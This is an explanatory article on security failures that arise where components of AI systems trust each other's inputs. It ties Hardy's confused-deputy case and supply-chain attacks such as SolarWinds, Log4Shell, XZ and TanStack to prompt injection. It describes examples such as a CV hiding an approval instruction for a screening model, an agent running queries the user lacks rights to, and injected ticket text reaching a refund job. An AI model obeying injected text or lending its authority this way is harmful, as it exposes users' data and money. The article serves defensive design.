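# Security Failures in AI Systems Whose Components Trust Different Inputs

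## What it means for components to trust different inputs

An AI product usually consists of several connected programs. A company's support assistant, for instance, may combine a large language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment) with a search engine for company documents, a filter for offensive content and a program that sends email. Security failures can arise from the connections between these programs even when each one works as its makers intended. A stranger can read private files or send messages in somebody else's name because one program relies on something about its input that no other program has ensured. Engineers ran into such failures on shared computers in the 1970s.

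### Components, tools and authority

A *component* is a part of a system with its own inputs, outputs and permissions. The email program in the support assistant is a component, and so is an employee who has to approve refunds. A *compound AI system* does its task with several interacting components, at least one of them an AI model. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) gives ChatGPT Plus as an example. OpenAI had connected a model to a web browser, a Python interpreter and an image generator, and the model determined when to use each. Developers had good reasons to build this way, including safety. A filter can catch bad output, and a retrieval step can restrict users to the files they may open. Zaharia and colleagues warn, however, that a chatbot with a content filter can carry unforeseen security risks that a model alone does not.

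An *agent* is a model that chooses and carries out actions through tools to complete a task. For example, an agent asked to book a train to Leeds looks up departures and fills in the operator's booking form. A *tool* is a function outside the model that the model can call, such as a calendar lookup or a command that deletes a file. The application gives the model a list of tool definitions. To call a tool, the model writes a structured request, and the application executes it and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that an agent's reasoning has external effects only through these calls.

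The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that gives AI applications a common interface to outside tools and data, so developers no longer have to write a separate connection for every data source. An assistant can use it to read its user's Google Calendar, for example. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* distinguishes MCP servers, which expose data and functions, from MCP clients, the AI applications that connect to them. The MCP specification, in *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them automatically. It recommends that a human be able to refuse a call, but does not require it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

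*Authority* is what a component is able and permitted to do. For example, a support assistant that holds the password to a mailbox has the authority to send email from it. Knowing who made a request is not enough to determine whether they have the authority to make it. This is harder to determine in an agent system because the user who set the task, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the passwords and the service that receives the request may all be different parties.

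In engineering, a component *trusts* a property of its input when it needs that property to work correctly but doesn't check for it. This reliance may or may not be justified. A *trust boundary* is a place where data or commands pass between parts that are trusted to different degrees, such as the point where a stranger's email enters the text that a company's assistant reads. *Prompt injection* is an attack across such a boundary in which someone places text in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the CV.

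### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing records in about 1977. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts the incident, with changes only to details he thought inessential.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's engineers then made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler its own permission, a "home files license", which let it write to files in its home directory. The billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory.

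A customer learned the name (SYSX)BILL and entered it as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open for writing. The operating system looked up the compiler's permissions, found the license and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Each program did its own job correctly. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write in SYSX, and the compiler sent debugging output where the customer asked. Hardy considered the obvious extra checks and found a fault in each. The compiler could refuse file names outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reason to use such names. It could refuse the directory SYSX, but that name did not exist when its programmers wrote the code, and somebody with proper access might want output there. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL in particular, but then somebody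 would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code for debugging output was correct when written and, by Hardy's account, became wrong when the engineers added the license.

He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its license. It needed the license for the statistics file, but it should have used only the customer's authority for the debugging file. It had no way to specify which authority a given request used.

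A *confused deputy*, a term from the title of Hardy's paper, is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, because it cannot tell whose request it serves. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces this to four conditions: a user lacks some privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. Hardy's compiler meets these conditions, but they are too broad. The Unix program that lets people change their passwords also meets them, since it edits a file that its users cannot edit themselves, yet it is working as intended. The definition also needs a condition that nobody meant the privilege to serve the request. In Hardy's case, the request carried only a name, and the operating system supplied the permission because the compiler had it.

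Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" and state which authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two hats. Hardy came to prefer *capabilities*, references that both identify a file and authorise whoever holds them to use it. A customer can give the compiler a capability for the debugging file but not for the billing records, because the customer has no capability for those. The Model Context Protocol specification of July 2026 also distinguishes identifying something from authorising its use. A server that keeps a shopping basket between calls, for example, gives the model a handle that identifies the basket. The specification warns that such a handle "is a name, not a capability", so a server that authenticates its callers should check the caller's authorisation every time it receives the handle.

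An agent can become a confused deputy without hostile text or a clever file name. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who logs in properly and asks an agent to show all salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, it makes the same mistake as the compiler.

### Assumptions and guarantees

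*Assume-guarantee contracts* are a standard way for engineers to write down what each part of a system needs and what it provides. Each component $i$ has an assumption $A_i$ about its inputs and a guarantee $G_i$ about its outputs, and it delivers $G_i$ if its inputs meet $A_i$. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) is a book-length treatment of these contracts, and Xiao and colleagues apply them to language-model agents.

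In the example of Xiao and colleagues, an agent issues refunds. It assumes that a policy service provides valid authorization information, and it guarantees that no refund goes over the authorized limit. In set notation, a component with possible behaviours $M$ satisfies its contract when

$$M \subseteq G \cup \overline{A},$$

where $\overline{A}$ contains every case in which the assumption fails. The second term matters a good deal for security. Once the assumption fails, anything the component does is compatible with its contract. If the policy service sends an invalid limit and the agent pays out too much, the agent has still met its specification.

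Now join two components, so that the output of $j$ becomes the input of $i$. The link is sound only if

$$G_j \Rightarrow A_i.$$

Every output that $j$ may send must be one that $i$ can safely receive, so $G_j$ must imply $A_i$. A *trust mismatch* is a link where this implication fails because at least one possible output satisfies $G_j$ but violates $A_i$. Such an output may be so rare that the link carries harmless traffic for years, but an attacker can search for it. Where several components feed $i$, their guarantees together must imply $A_i$. Since $j$ delivers $G_j$ only when its own inputs satisfy $A_j$, a mismatch early in a chain can also make later links unsafe, even if those links have no mismatch of their own.

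Hardy used no such notation, but his case fits it closely. Write $U(f)$ for "the customer may write file $f$" and $L(f)$ for "the compiler's license covers file $f$". The operating system's answer to a request is an input to the compiler, and the code for debugging output assumes something about that answer:

$$A:\ \text{if the system opens } f, \text{ then } U(f).$$

Before the license existed, the compiler ran on the customer's authority alone. The system opened $f$ only if $U(f)$ was true, so any file that opened was one the customer could write, and the compiler's code relied on this. With the license, the system opened $f$ if $U(f)$ *or* $L(f)$ was true, so a file could open even if the customer was not allowed to write it. This happened with (SYSX)BILL, for which $U$ was false and $L$ was true.

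One can also describe the gap from the other side. The operating system treated any request from the compiler to write in SYSX as serving the compiler's own purposes, but the compiler didn't ensure this, since it passed along whatever name the customer typed. Both descriptions are correct, but they make different parties responsible for the repair.

*CONTINUITY* (2026), which also expresses agent controls as assume-guarantee contracts, calls this class of failure "security-context discontinuity". It occurs when a fact that matters for security is lost, weakened or reinterpreted as it passes from one control to the next. At Tymshare, the lost fact was whose authority the compiler should use to write the debugging file.

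### How a mismatch differs from a coding error

Suppose a Tymshare programmer had mistyped the name of the statistics file, causing the compiler to overwrite the billing records. The damage would have been the same, but the investigation would have been short. Testing the compiler alone would have exposed the faulty line, and its maintainers would have corrected it. In the notation above, a component with an ordinary bug receives inputs that meet $A_i$ but fails to deliver $G_i$.

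Every component can pass its own tests despite a mismatch in which inputs they trust. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) reports on eight formal models of agent protocols working in combination. Automated checking found counterexamples to 30 of the 43 security requirements derived for the places where the protocols meet. A protocol could satisfy its own checks and still fail once another protocol took its outputs as trusted inputs. Because the requirements were written for the risky boundaries of formal models, these results don't show how often deployed products fail. The finding about responsibility probably applies better to those products. The most security-critical logic often sat in the bridge or relay between two protocols, a component that neither protocol's specification normally covers.

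Although a programmer could reasonably blame every mismatch on a missing check, Hardy's list of rejected checks shows that the right place for the check may be a matter of choice, and that a check which closes the gap can break legitimate uses. Rules also accumulate. The last time Hardy wrote down Tymshare's conditions for a program to open a file, they took fourteen logical "ands" and "ors". Each new restriction broke a program that had worked, while adding a permission risked making a secure program insecure.

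### Why language models make mismatches common

Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. A web shop that looks up a customer's name in a database can send the query and the name separately, so the database never executes the name as a command. David C says that a language model has no equivalent. The developer's instructions, the user's question, a retrieved web page and the results of earlier tool calls all go into one stream of text, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the untrusted parts, which makes attacks harder, but the markers are also text in the stream.

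An application that acts on a model's replies depends on the instructions in the model's input coming from people entitled to give them, but the components that supply that input may not ensure this. A document search ensures, at best, that a document is relevant, and a mailbox ensures less because anyone can write to it. Surapani and colleagues recommend separately tracking who passed authority to whom and where each piece of content came from, and they note that tools are involved in both. For example, an agent needs authority to open an inbox, which then gives it text written by strangers. In their terms, the text in a successful injection borrows the authority of the human user.

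Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that no amount of training can fully remove the problem. Such a model first converts each fragment of text into a list of numbers, and the word "the" becomes the same list whether it stands in the developer's instructions or in an attacker's email. Take a representation from inside the model, equally likely to stem from trusted or untrusted text, and guess which. Even the best possible guesser errs with probability

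$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions to 1 when the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the guesser is wrong one time in twenty. For the initial representations the overlap is plain, because trusted and untrusted text share a vocabulary. For the later ones, which take in the surrounding context and drive the model's decisions, Pant and colleagues assume overlap and do not derive it, so the theorem is weakest where it matters most. It also gives no rate at which attacks succeed. Nor does it cover systems in which a mechanism outside the model decides whether a tool call goes ahead, or designs that keep trusted and untrusted text structurally apart.

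David C reaches a similar position without a theorem. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers could fix Hardy's compiler by giving it a way to specify whose authority it was using. With a model, he argues, they should expect some confusion to remain and limit what the model can do, mainly through safeguards that contain no language model. One class of these safeguards is information-flow control, in which software outside the model labels data by its source.

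The same problem can arise when agents delegate work to one another. An agent that lacks a permission can ask an agent that has it to act for it, and the second agent may treat the request as legitimate. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language models are especially prone to this because developers do not generally train them to question the authority behind a prompt.

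A second mismatch occurs at the model's output, which can be no more trustworthy than the least trusted text in the stream. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where the code of 40 popular open-source agent systems calls a model and acts on the reply. Unlike ordinary code, a model call cannot be written to guarantee a property of its result, so the property is assured only where the surrounding program checks for it. Of the outputs, 48% could determine which operations ran next or could themselves run as code, and 73% of those never reached a person. One system, the coding agent CodeWhale, ran a model's reply as a Python program whenever the reply contained a certain kind of code block. It never checked whether anyone had approved running the code, so a file that the agent read could end up controlling a process on the user's machine.

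To find missing checks, Weng and colleagues had one AI agent work out what each call should require without seeing the code and another extract what the code enforced, then compared the two. Human reviewers examined every step. Although 82% of the calls had checks both before and after, 63% of the expected requirements went unmet, and only 5.3% of the calls met all of theirs. These percentages depend on the study's judgment of what a call should require, and most unmet requirements gave an attacker nothing to exploit. But 114 of the gaps lay on a possible attack path. The researchers traced these to 60 mechanisms and got 38 of them to work in running systems. A small change to the code stopped all 38, which suggests that mismatches can be far easier to fix than to notice.

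## What earlier supply-chain failures show

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They download ready-made *packages* of code from public collections called registries, compile everything with tools that other people maintain, and send the result to users as an update. The code, people and services involved make up the program's *supply chain*. Most stages have their own checks, but in five well-documented failures between 2020 and 2026, harmful code ran because a later stage relied on something that no earlier check had established.

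Two checks come up repeatedly. A *cryptographic hash* is a short string of digits computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and with a modern hash function nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. A *digital signature* is a code for a given file that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can verify. A valid signature shows that somebody with the key signed exactly this file, but not how the file was made.

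### SolarWinds: a file swapped during the build

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. The developers stored its source code in a repository, a build server compiled it, and SolarWinds signed the finished updates so that customers could verify where they came from. In 2020 some of those updates contained a *backdoor*, a hidden way in for outsiders, although the source code in the repository did not.

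CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the firms that investigated the breach, explains how this happened. Intruders had installed a program, which CrowdStrike calls SUNSPOT, on the build server. Every second, it looked for a running copy of MsBuild, Microsoft's tool for compiling projects, and read that copy's memory to check whether it was compiling Orion. If so, SUNSPOT backed up one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and replaced it with a version containing the backdoor. When the compiler had finished, SUNSPOT restored the original and deleted the backup. A developer who reviewed the stored code before or after the build would not have found the backdoor.

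A failed build would have prompted SolarWinds' developers to investigate, so the intruders avoided causing one. Their malware, SUNSPOT, replaced a source file only if its hash matched the version they had written the backdoor for, and the inserted code switched off compiler warnings about itself. SolarWinds could have used a similar check defensively, hashing each source file as the compiler read it and comparing the hash with that of the approved version.

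The signature guaranteed that an update had come out of SolarWinds' build process, but customers assumed that the update also contained what SolarWinds' developers had written.

The Hacker News (2021) dates the first breach of SolarWinds' network to 4 September 2019, and a timestamp in the SUNSPOT malware suggests that the intruders compiled it on 20 February 2020. The attack became public in December 2020, fifteen months after the first breach, when the security company FireEye traced a break-in on its own network to SolarWinds' Orion software. According to SC Media, SolarWinds later acknowledged that two customer support inquiries appeared to have been related to the attack, and that it might have caught the intruders sooner if it had followed up on those inquiries.

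Installing a clean version of Orion was not enough to remove the intruders, because they had used the backdoor to get into victims' other systems. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), which compares the two incidents, notes that organisations did not understand the extent of these further break-ins until well after FireEye's report.

### Dependency confusion: the right name and the wrong package

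Many companies use public packages alongside their own, which they keep on a private registry. A project's package file lists the packages it needs by name, and an installer fetches them. Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021) recounts how the security researcher Alex Birsan read such a file in a public PayPal project and noticed names that did not exist on npm, the public registry for JavaScript, because they belonged to PayPal's private packages. Birsan wondered which package an installer would fetch if somebody registered the same name on npm.

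When a public package had the same name as a private one, the installer often chose the public one. Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* explains that the attacker only had to give the public package a higher version number. Willison (2021), in *10th February 2021*, points to an option of pip, the Python installer, that adds a second registry to the default one. With the option set, pip checked both registries and installed whichever version was highest, though a developer might reasonably read the option as "look here as well for our own packages".

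Birsan registered names of this kind, and machines at Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies installed and ran his code. The companies paid him more than $130,000 for reporting the flaw. *Dependency Confusion* (Hasnain, 2021) quotes him calling squatting on valid internal names "a nearly sure-fire method" of getting into some of the biggest technology companies.

Nothing had malfunctioned. The public registry had accepted a name that was free, and the installer had picked the newest version of the package with that name. The developers meant their own company's package but had not specified this in the file they wrote. The package name therefore led to the wrong package, whereas in Hardy's case a file name led to the right file under the wrong authority.

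Each company opened the gap by choosing a private name that was still available in public, so the gap has no single starting date and no single patch could close it. *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), records that organisations fixed it one repository or one build at a time. Python users could switch to a pip option that replaces the default registry instead of adding to it, but CNCF was not sure that every installer had an equivalent. CNCF was also unsure how to classify the cause. It considered "negligence" in configuration the closest fit, but allowed that the fault may have lain with the build system's administrators or with the tools.

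### Log4Shell: log text that the library executed

Log4j is a free Java library that programs use to record what they are doing. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. A web shop might use it to record a failed login, including the user name the visitor typed. The shop's programmers treat that name as inert text that sits in a file until somebody reads it.

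Log4j could replace certain expressions in a log message with values it looked up. In July 2013 a member of the public submitted a patch to let these lookups use JNDI, a Java interface for finding data and objects by name, including on other computers. The maintainers accepted it on 18 July. From then on, anyone who could get a suitable expression into a log message, for example by typing it into a login form, could make the server fetch a program from a machine of their choice and run it. Application programmers assumed that Log4j would not act on the text they logged, but the lookup code was safe only if that text came from someone entitled to give the server commands.

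An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw, later known as Log4Shell, on 24 November 2021, more than eight years after the patch that introduced it. Log4j's developers told the Cyber Safety Review Board that automated security testing would not have caught it. The Board concluded that a focused review by someone who understood the risks of JNDI could have caught it, but that the project's volunteers had no resources for one in 2013.

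The repair took several attempts. The maintainers worked on it in public, as open-source projects usually do, and tagged a release candidate on 6 December. Three days later a Chinese security company, BoundaryX, posted a redacted screenshot of an attack on the messaging service WeChat. The post analysed the release candidate, so the Board thought it reasonable to suppose that the public fix had revealed the flaw, though it could not verify this. Apache brought the release forward to 10 December. The new version, 2.15.0, disabled lookups in messages by default and restricted which servers JNDI could contact.

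Text from strangers could still reach the lookup code by another route. An application can attach a value, such as a login name, to every log line of a session, and whoever configures the logging can have Log4j insert that value through a lookup. Log4j then also evaluated any expressions inside the value. In December the Apache Software Foundation described this flaw as a denial of service, meaning that an attacker could crash the program, and released version 2.16.0 on the 13th. Apache Log4j's *Security* page now describes it as remote code execution, with a severity of 9.0 out of 10. Version 2.17.0 followed because a value containing a lookup of itself could send the library into endless recursion. Version 2.17.1, the fourth release in less than three weeks, dealt with attackers who could edit the logging configuration.

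The 2.15.0 patch repaired one sender's guarantee $G_j$, but another sender to the same receiver was still unsecured, so the guarantees together still did not imply $A_i$. The Log4j project has since written a threat model that treats configuration as safe input under the programmer's control and excludes attacks that require changing it. Under this model, the flaw fixed in 2.17.1 would no longer count as a vulnerability.

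Users could not install any of these releases until they had found Log4j, which was often inside another package within a product. Apache keeps no list of who uses its software. A *software bill of materials*, a list of the components in a product, should help, but none of the groups that the Board interviewed about such lists had used one to find vulnerable copies. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the response. Some organisations temporarily relied on firewalls that searched incoming requests for suspicious expressions, although the text a firewall checks may differ from the text Log4j eventually evaluates. The Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, but noted that nobody collects authoritative figures. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

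### XZ Utils: an archive that differed from the repository

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools, and its library, liblzma, is part of most Linux systems. Its source code was available in a public repository, which records the author and date of each change, and in an archive that the maintainers made for each release. Linux distributions such as Debian built their packages from the archives. People generally assumed that the repository and the archives matched, apart from some generated files that help with compilation.

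The release archives of xz versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 did not match the project's public repository. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that a build file in the archives contained a line that was missing from the repository. During compilation, this line started a hidden script, which extracted more code from two compressed files and inserted it into the library. Those two files were in the public repository all along, labelled as test data, although no test in version 5.6.0 used them. One was supposedly a corrupt archive, so nobody would expect its contents to make sense.

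The script continued only on 64-bit Intel-type Linux machines with certain compilation tools, and only during the build of a Debian or RPM package, the two main formats in which distributions ship software. Freund thought this last condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

The XZ backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not itself use liblzma, the XZ library that contained the backdoor. But Debian and several other distributions had modified OpenSSH to report its status to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, and systemd's library loaded liblzma. Once loaded, the backdoor redirected a function that OpenSSH calls when it verifies a login key. The distributions had therefore made OpenSSH depend on XZ without its own developers ever deciding that it should.

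Signatures offered no protection against the XZ backdoor because the attacker was a maintainer. The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, had contributed to XZ for a long time. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* shows Jia Tan summarising an upcoming release in September 2022 and merging changes directly into the repository by that December. Lasse Collin, the original maintainer, confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed both backdoored archives, so a distributor who verified the signatures would have found them valid.

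Andres Freund, who describes himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, noticed that logins on his Debian test systems were using a lot of processor time. Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, was also reporting problems. A failed login took 0.30 seconds with the old version of the XZ library and 0.81 seconds with the new one. He first suspected Debian's package, then traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ itself and published his findings on 29 March 2024. According to *Security Alert* (2024), version 5.6.0 had come out in late February and 5.6.1 on 9 March, so the backdoored code had been publicly available for about five weeks. Most distributions that adopted either version had included it only in pre-release systems.

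On the day of Freund's report, Liguori (2024) argued in *Re* against trusting even archives from before version 5.6.0, the obvious replacements, because the attacker had a signing key and could have altered them. However, Collin later said that he had made every archive carrying his own signature and that Jia Tan had never had access to the project's main website. A clean version, 5.6.2, appeared on 29 May. According to the encyclopedia article *XZ Utils backdoor*, researchers at the security company Binarly still found the backdoor in August 2025 in several ready-made Debian system images on Docker Hub, a public download site. Debian's developers declined to remove the images, describing them as historical artifacts.

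### TanStack: a genuine release process that published malware

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm within about six minutes, without stealing a password or changing the release procedure. In an account written the same day and reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, the project's Tanner Linsley traces the attack through three places where one part of the system trusted another.

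TanStack used GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated jobs. Outsiders propose changes to a project by copying it, editing the copy and submitting a *pull request*. GitHub normally runs jobs on a newcomer's code only after a maintainer approves. One TanStack job, which measured how large the libraries would be after a proposed change, used a trigger that skips this approval. The trigger is safe for jobs that don't execute the proposed code, such as adding labels, but this job executed the code when it built the libraries.

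The job's author had seen the danger and given the job read-only permissions. These did not cover the cache, a shared store where GitHub keeps downloaded packages so that later jobs run faster. GitHub saves to the cache with a separate credential, and jobs started by this trigger share their cache with jobs on the project's main branch. At 11:29 UTC, GitHub saved a package store that the attacker's code had tampered with. Two minutes later, the attacker replaced the pull request with an empty one and closed it.

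Nothing further happened for almost eight hours. At 19:15 a maintainer merged somebody else's harmless fix, which started the release job. That job looked up the cache entry for its list of required packages and restored the attacker's files. The key to the entry was a hash, but a hash of the *list*. It established that the entry was filed under the right list, not that the packages in it were the right ones. (Clinejection, an attack earlier in 2026 that began with text read by an AI agent, also passed through a build cache.)

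The release job had permission to request a short-lived token identifying the job to npm. Malicious code from the cache searched the memory of the program running the job, found the token and sent packages directly to npm. The job's official publishing step never ran because the tests before it had failed. npm was configured to accept releases from this job on this branch, and the token proved that the packages came from there. GitHub Advisory Database's *Malware in @tanstack/* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026) confirms that the attacker used the project's legitimate publishing arrangement and did not change the release job's definition.

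Outside researchers reported the attack within about half an hour. Linsley thought TanStack had been lucky, since a payload that did not break the tests might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. By 21:30 the maintainers had found the cause, emptied the caches and restructured the faulty job. Withdrawing the packages took longer because npm does not let maintainers remove a package that others depend on. They had to mark the versions as unsafe and wait for npm's staff to remove them.

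The malware copied passwords and keys from any machine that installed it, and the victims' repairs took longer than TanStack's. At Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, it ran at 19:21, about a minute after the first malicious release. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), staff replaced the credentials they believed the malware had taken but missed one. Three days later, intruders used that credential to start copying the company's code repositories, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay. An outside investigation ended on 18 June and found no tampering with the code delivered to users.

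OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' computers and took a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates that identify OpenAI's apps as genuine, so the company replaced the certificates and asked Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. It found no sign that anyone had accessed user data or misused the certificates. After an earlier attack on a package called Axios, OpenAI had begun introducing settings that, among other things, refuse packages below a minimum age. These settings would have blocked the download, but the two computers had not received them yet.

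### What reproducible builds, provenance and pinning prove

A *reproducible build* lets people check that a published program matches its source code. Normally, compiling the same source twice gives slightly different files, because compilers record details such as the time and the directory name. Developers can remove these differences, so that the same source compiled in a specified environment always gives the same file. Independent parties then compile the program on their own machines and compare the hashes of their files with the published file's hash. If the hashes match, the published file is what that source produces, unless somebody has compromised all the machines in the same way.

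This would have exposed SUNSPOT if someone had rebuilt Orion on a machine without it. It would have been less useful against XZ, because two Debian developers who both started from Jia Tan's archive and used the same tools would have built identical backdoored libraries. They would also have had to compare the archive with the repository. Even a match between the repository and the finished program shows only that the program was built from that source, and somebody still has to read the source. Log4j would have passed every such test because its flaw was in the published code.

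*Signed provenance* is a statement, signed by the service that built a file, that identifies the source and build job the file came from. A user can then accept only packages built by a particular job from a particular repository. This rule would have stopped dependency confusion, because Birsan's packages would have had no signed statement that they came from PayPal's or Apple's builds. It would also have made the XZ attack harder. If a build service had assembled the archive from the repository, Jia Tan could not have added a line to the archive alone, and would have had to put the trigger in the repository, where others could read it.

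The provenance at TanStack was accurate but gave no protection. Runtime Verification (2026), a company that checks software with mathematical methods, notes that npm received properly signed releases with provenance from the real publisher. People had taken this to mean that the packages did what they were supposed to. Provenance identifies the job that produced a file, but any code running inside that job can use its identity. Linsley proposed either having a person review each release or checking that it came from the expected step within the job. Provenance would have had a similar problem at SolarWinds, since a compromised build server could have correctly recorded the clean source while compiling something else.

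Developers *pin* a dependency by recording the exact version they want, preferably with its hash. If $f_0$ is the file they chose and $f$ the file that arrives later, the installer accepts it only if

$$h(f) = h(f_0),$$

which for a sound hash function $h$ means, for all practical purposes, that $f$ and $f_0$ are identical. Projects that had pinned TanStack packages to earlier versions would not have fetched the malicious ones, and a pinned hash would have made the installer reject Birsan's substitutes. But pinning carries a bad choice forward as faithfully as a good one. A team that pinned XZ 5.6.1 would have gone on installing the backdoor, and a team that pinned an old Log4j would have kept Log4Shell until somebody changed the entry.

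A minimum age for new packages, the setting that OpenAI was introducing, relies on other people to find the problem first. A one-day delay would have been more than long enough to protect users from the TanStack attack, but far too short for the XZ backdoor. It would also have held back Log4j 2.15.0 on the day users most needed it, so a sensible policy has to let urgent security fixes through, and someone has to decide which releases qualify.

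### Why a hash cannot vouch for what a model reads

All of these remedies compare a file with one that somebody has already chosen or produced. Some parts of an AI system can be checked this way. A developer can pin a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or store the hash of a tool's description when a person approves it. If an MCP server later changes the description, the hashes will differ and the application can ask for approval again.

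Most of what an agent reads has no approved original, so there is no correct hash to check it against. A support assistant, for example, handles emails that nobody has seen before. Signing helps only a little. A valid signature may show which customer sent a message, but an honest customer can forward text that a stranger wrote.

Even an exact match establishes less for a text than for a program. A program's behaviour also depends on its surroundings, as the XZ backdoor demonstrated by staying inactive outside package builds. But its code fixes what it will do in each situation, and Freund and others could take the code apart to find the conditions. A text that a model reads contains no such rule. What the model writes next depends on the text $t$ together with everything else in its input, $c$, and on its weights, $\theta$:

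$$y \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c, t).$$

A matching hash of $t$ shows only that $t$ is unchanged. Suppose that an assistant summarises an email safely on Monday. On Tuesday its developers connect a refund tool and add an instruction to be helpful to dissatisfied customers. The same email, with the same hash, may now lead to a payment. Pinning $\theta$ and $c$ as well would make a past test more informative, but an agent's $c$ changes with every document it opens and every tool result it receives.

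Of the five cases, Log4Shell most resembles prompt injection. The harmful input was ordinary text that arrived while the system was running, so inspecting Log4j's files in advance could not have vetted it. Log4j's maintainers could disable the code that interpreted expressions in log messages and still keep logs, because separate code recorded the messages. A language model has no equivalent part to disable, because it takes in instructions and data as one stream.

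## Mapping what each component trusts

A hash can't show that a customer's email is safe for a model to read, so developers need to know what the rest of the system will do if it isn't. To work this out, they can map who can influence each component's input and what the component relies on being true of that input. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* locates most real-world failures in the "glue code" that connects a model to its tools, memory and data, although it gives no figures. David Brauchler of NCC Group, a security company that has attacked dozens of AI applications for its clients, reports in *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures* that the damaging flaws mostly came from mistaken assumptions about how models interact with the ordinary software around them.

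### The procedure

1. List the components, including stores, scheduled jobs, outside services and people.
2. For each component's input, list everyone who can write to it, directly or through another component.
3. Write down what the component assumes about that input, what authority it holds and who checks the assumption.
4. Mark every shared store and every link that exists only at run time.
5. Flag each assumption that no sender ensures and nobody checks.

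Published lists of trust boundaries help with the first step. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) describes seven in agent systems, including those between an agent and its tools and between stored memory and future sessions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) also includes the boundary between a tool registry and the developers who download from it.

The second step takes the most work, because the people who matter are often several links away. Let $D(c)$ be the people who can put data directly into component $c$, and let $W(c)$ be everyone who can influence its input. Then

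$$W(c) = D(c) \cup \bigcup_{j \to c} W(j),$$

where $j \to c$ means that component $j$ sends data to $c$. To compute the lists, start with the direct writers and keep adding the writers of each sender until no list grows any longer. This also works when components feed each other in a loop.

The fourth step is included because some links are hard to find by reading code. Two components can be linked through a *shared store*, which is a cache, file, memory or database that one writes and the other reads. The writer's code may not mention the reader, as with the GitHub cache in the TanStack attack. Other links form only while the system runs, for example when an agent picks one of several hundred tools or starts a second agent to help it.

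### A help-desk agent

In an invented example, an online shop sells kitchen appliances, and customers describe their problems in a ticket form. A model reads each ticket, looks up passages in a document index and writes a reply, which an email program sends. The index holds articles by the shop's staff and copies of solved tickets, so the model can look up what worked before.

The model also saves a summary of every ticket, with a field for any refund due. The shop's developers created this summary store for their monthly reports. A year later, another team wrote a job that reads the new summaries every night and pays the refunds. The team decided that nobody could tamper with the store because "only our model writes there".

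| Component | Who can write to its input | What it assumes | Authority | Who checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket form | Anyone with a web browser | The text fits the length limit | Create a ticket | The form | Met |
| Document index (shared store) | Staff; customers, through copied tickets | Every passage is correct and any customer may see it | Supply passages to the model | Staff check articles; nobody checks copied tickets | Unmet |
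| Model (picks passages at run time) | Developers; customers, through tickets and the index; staff, through the index | Instructions come only from the shop | Write summaries and replies | Nobody | Unmet |
| Summary store (shared store) | The model, and everyone who can write to the model's input | Each entry comes from the model's account | Give entries to the shop's other programs | The store, by password | Met |
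| Nightly refund job (link exists only at run time) | Everyone who can influence the summary store | A refund in a summary is one that the shop owes | Pay up to £200 per ticket | Nobody | Unmet |
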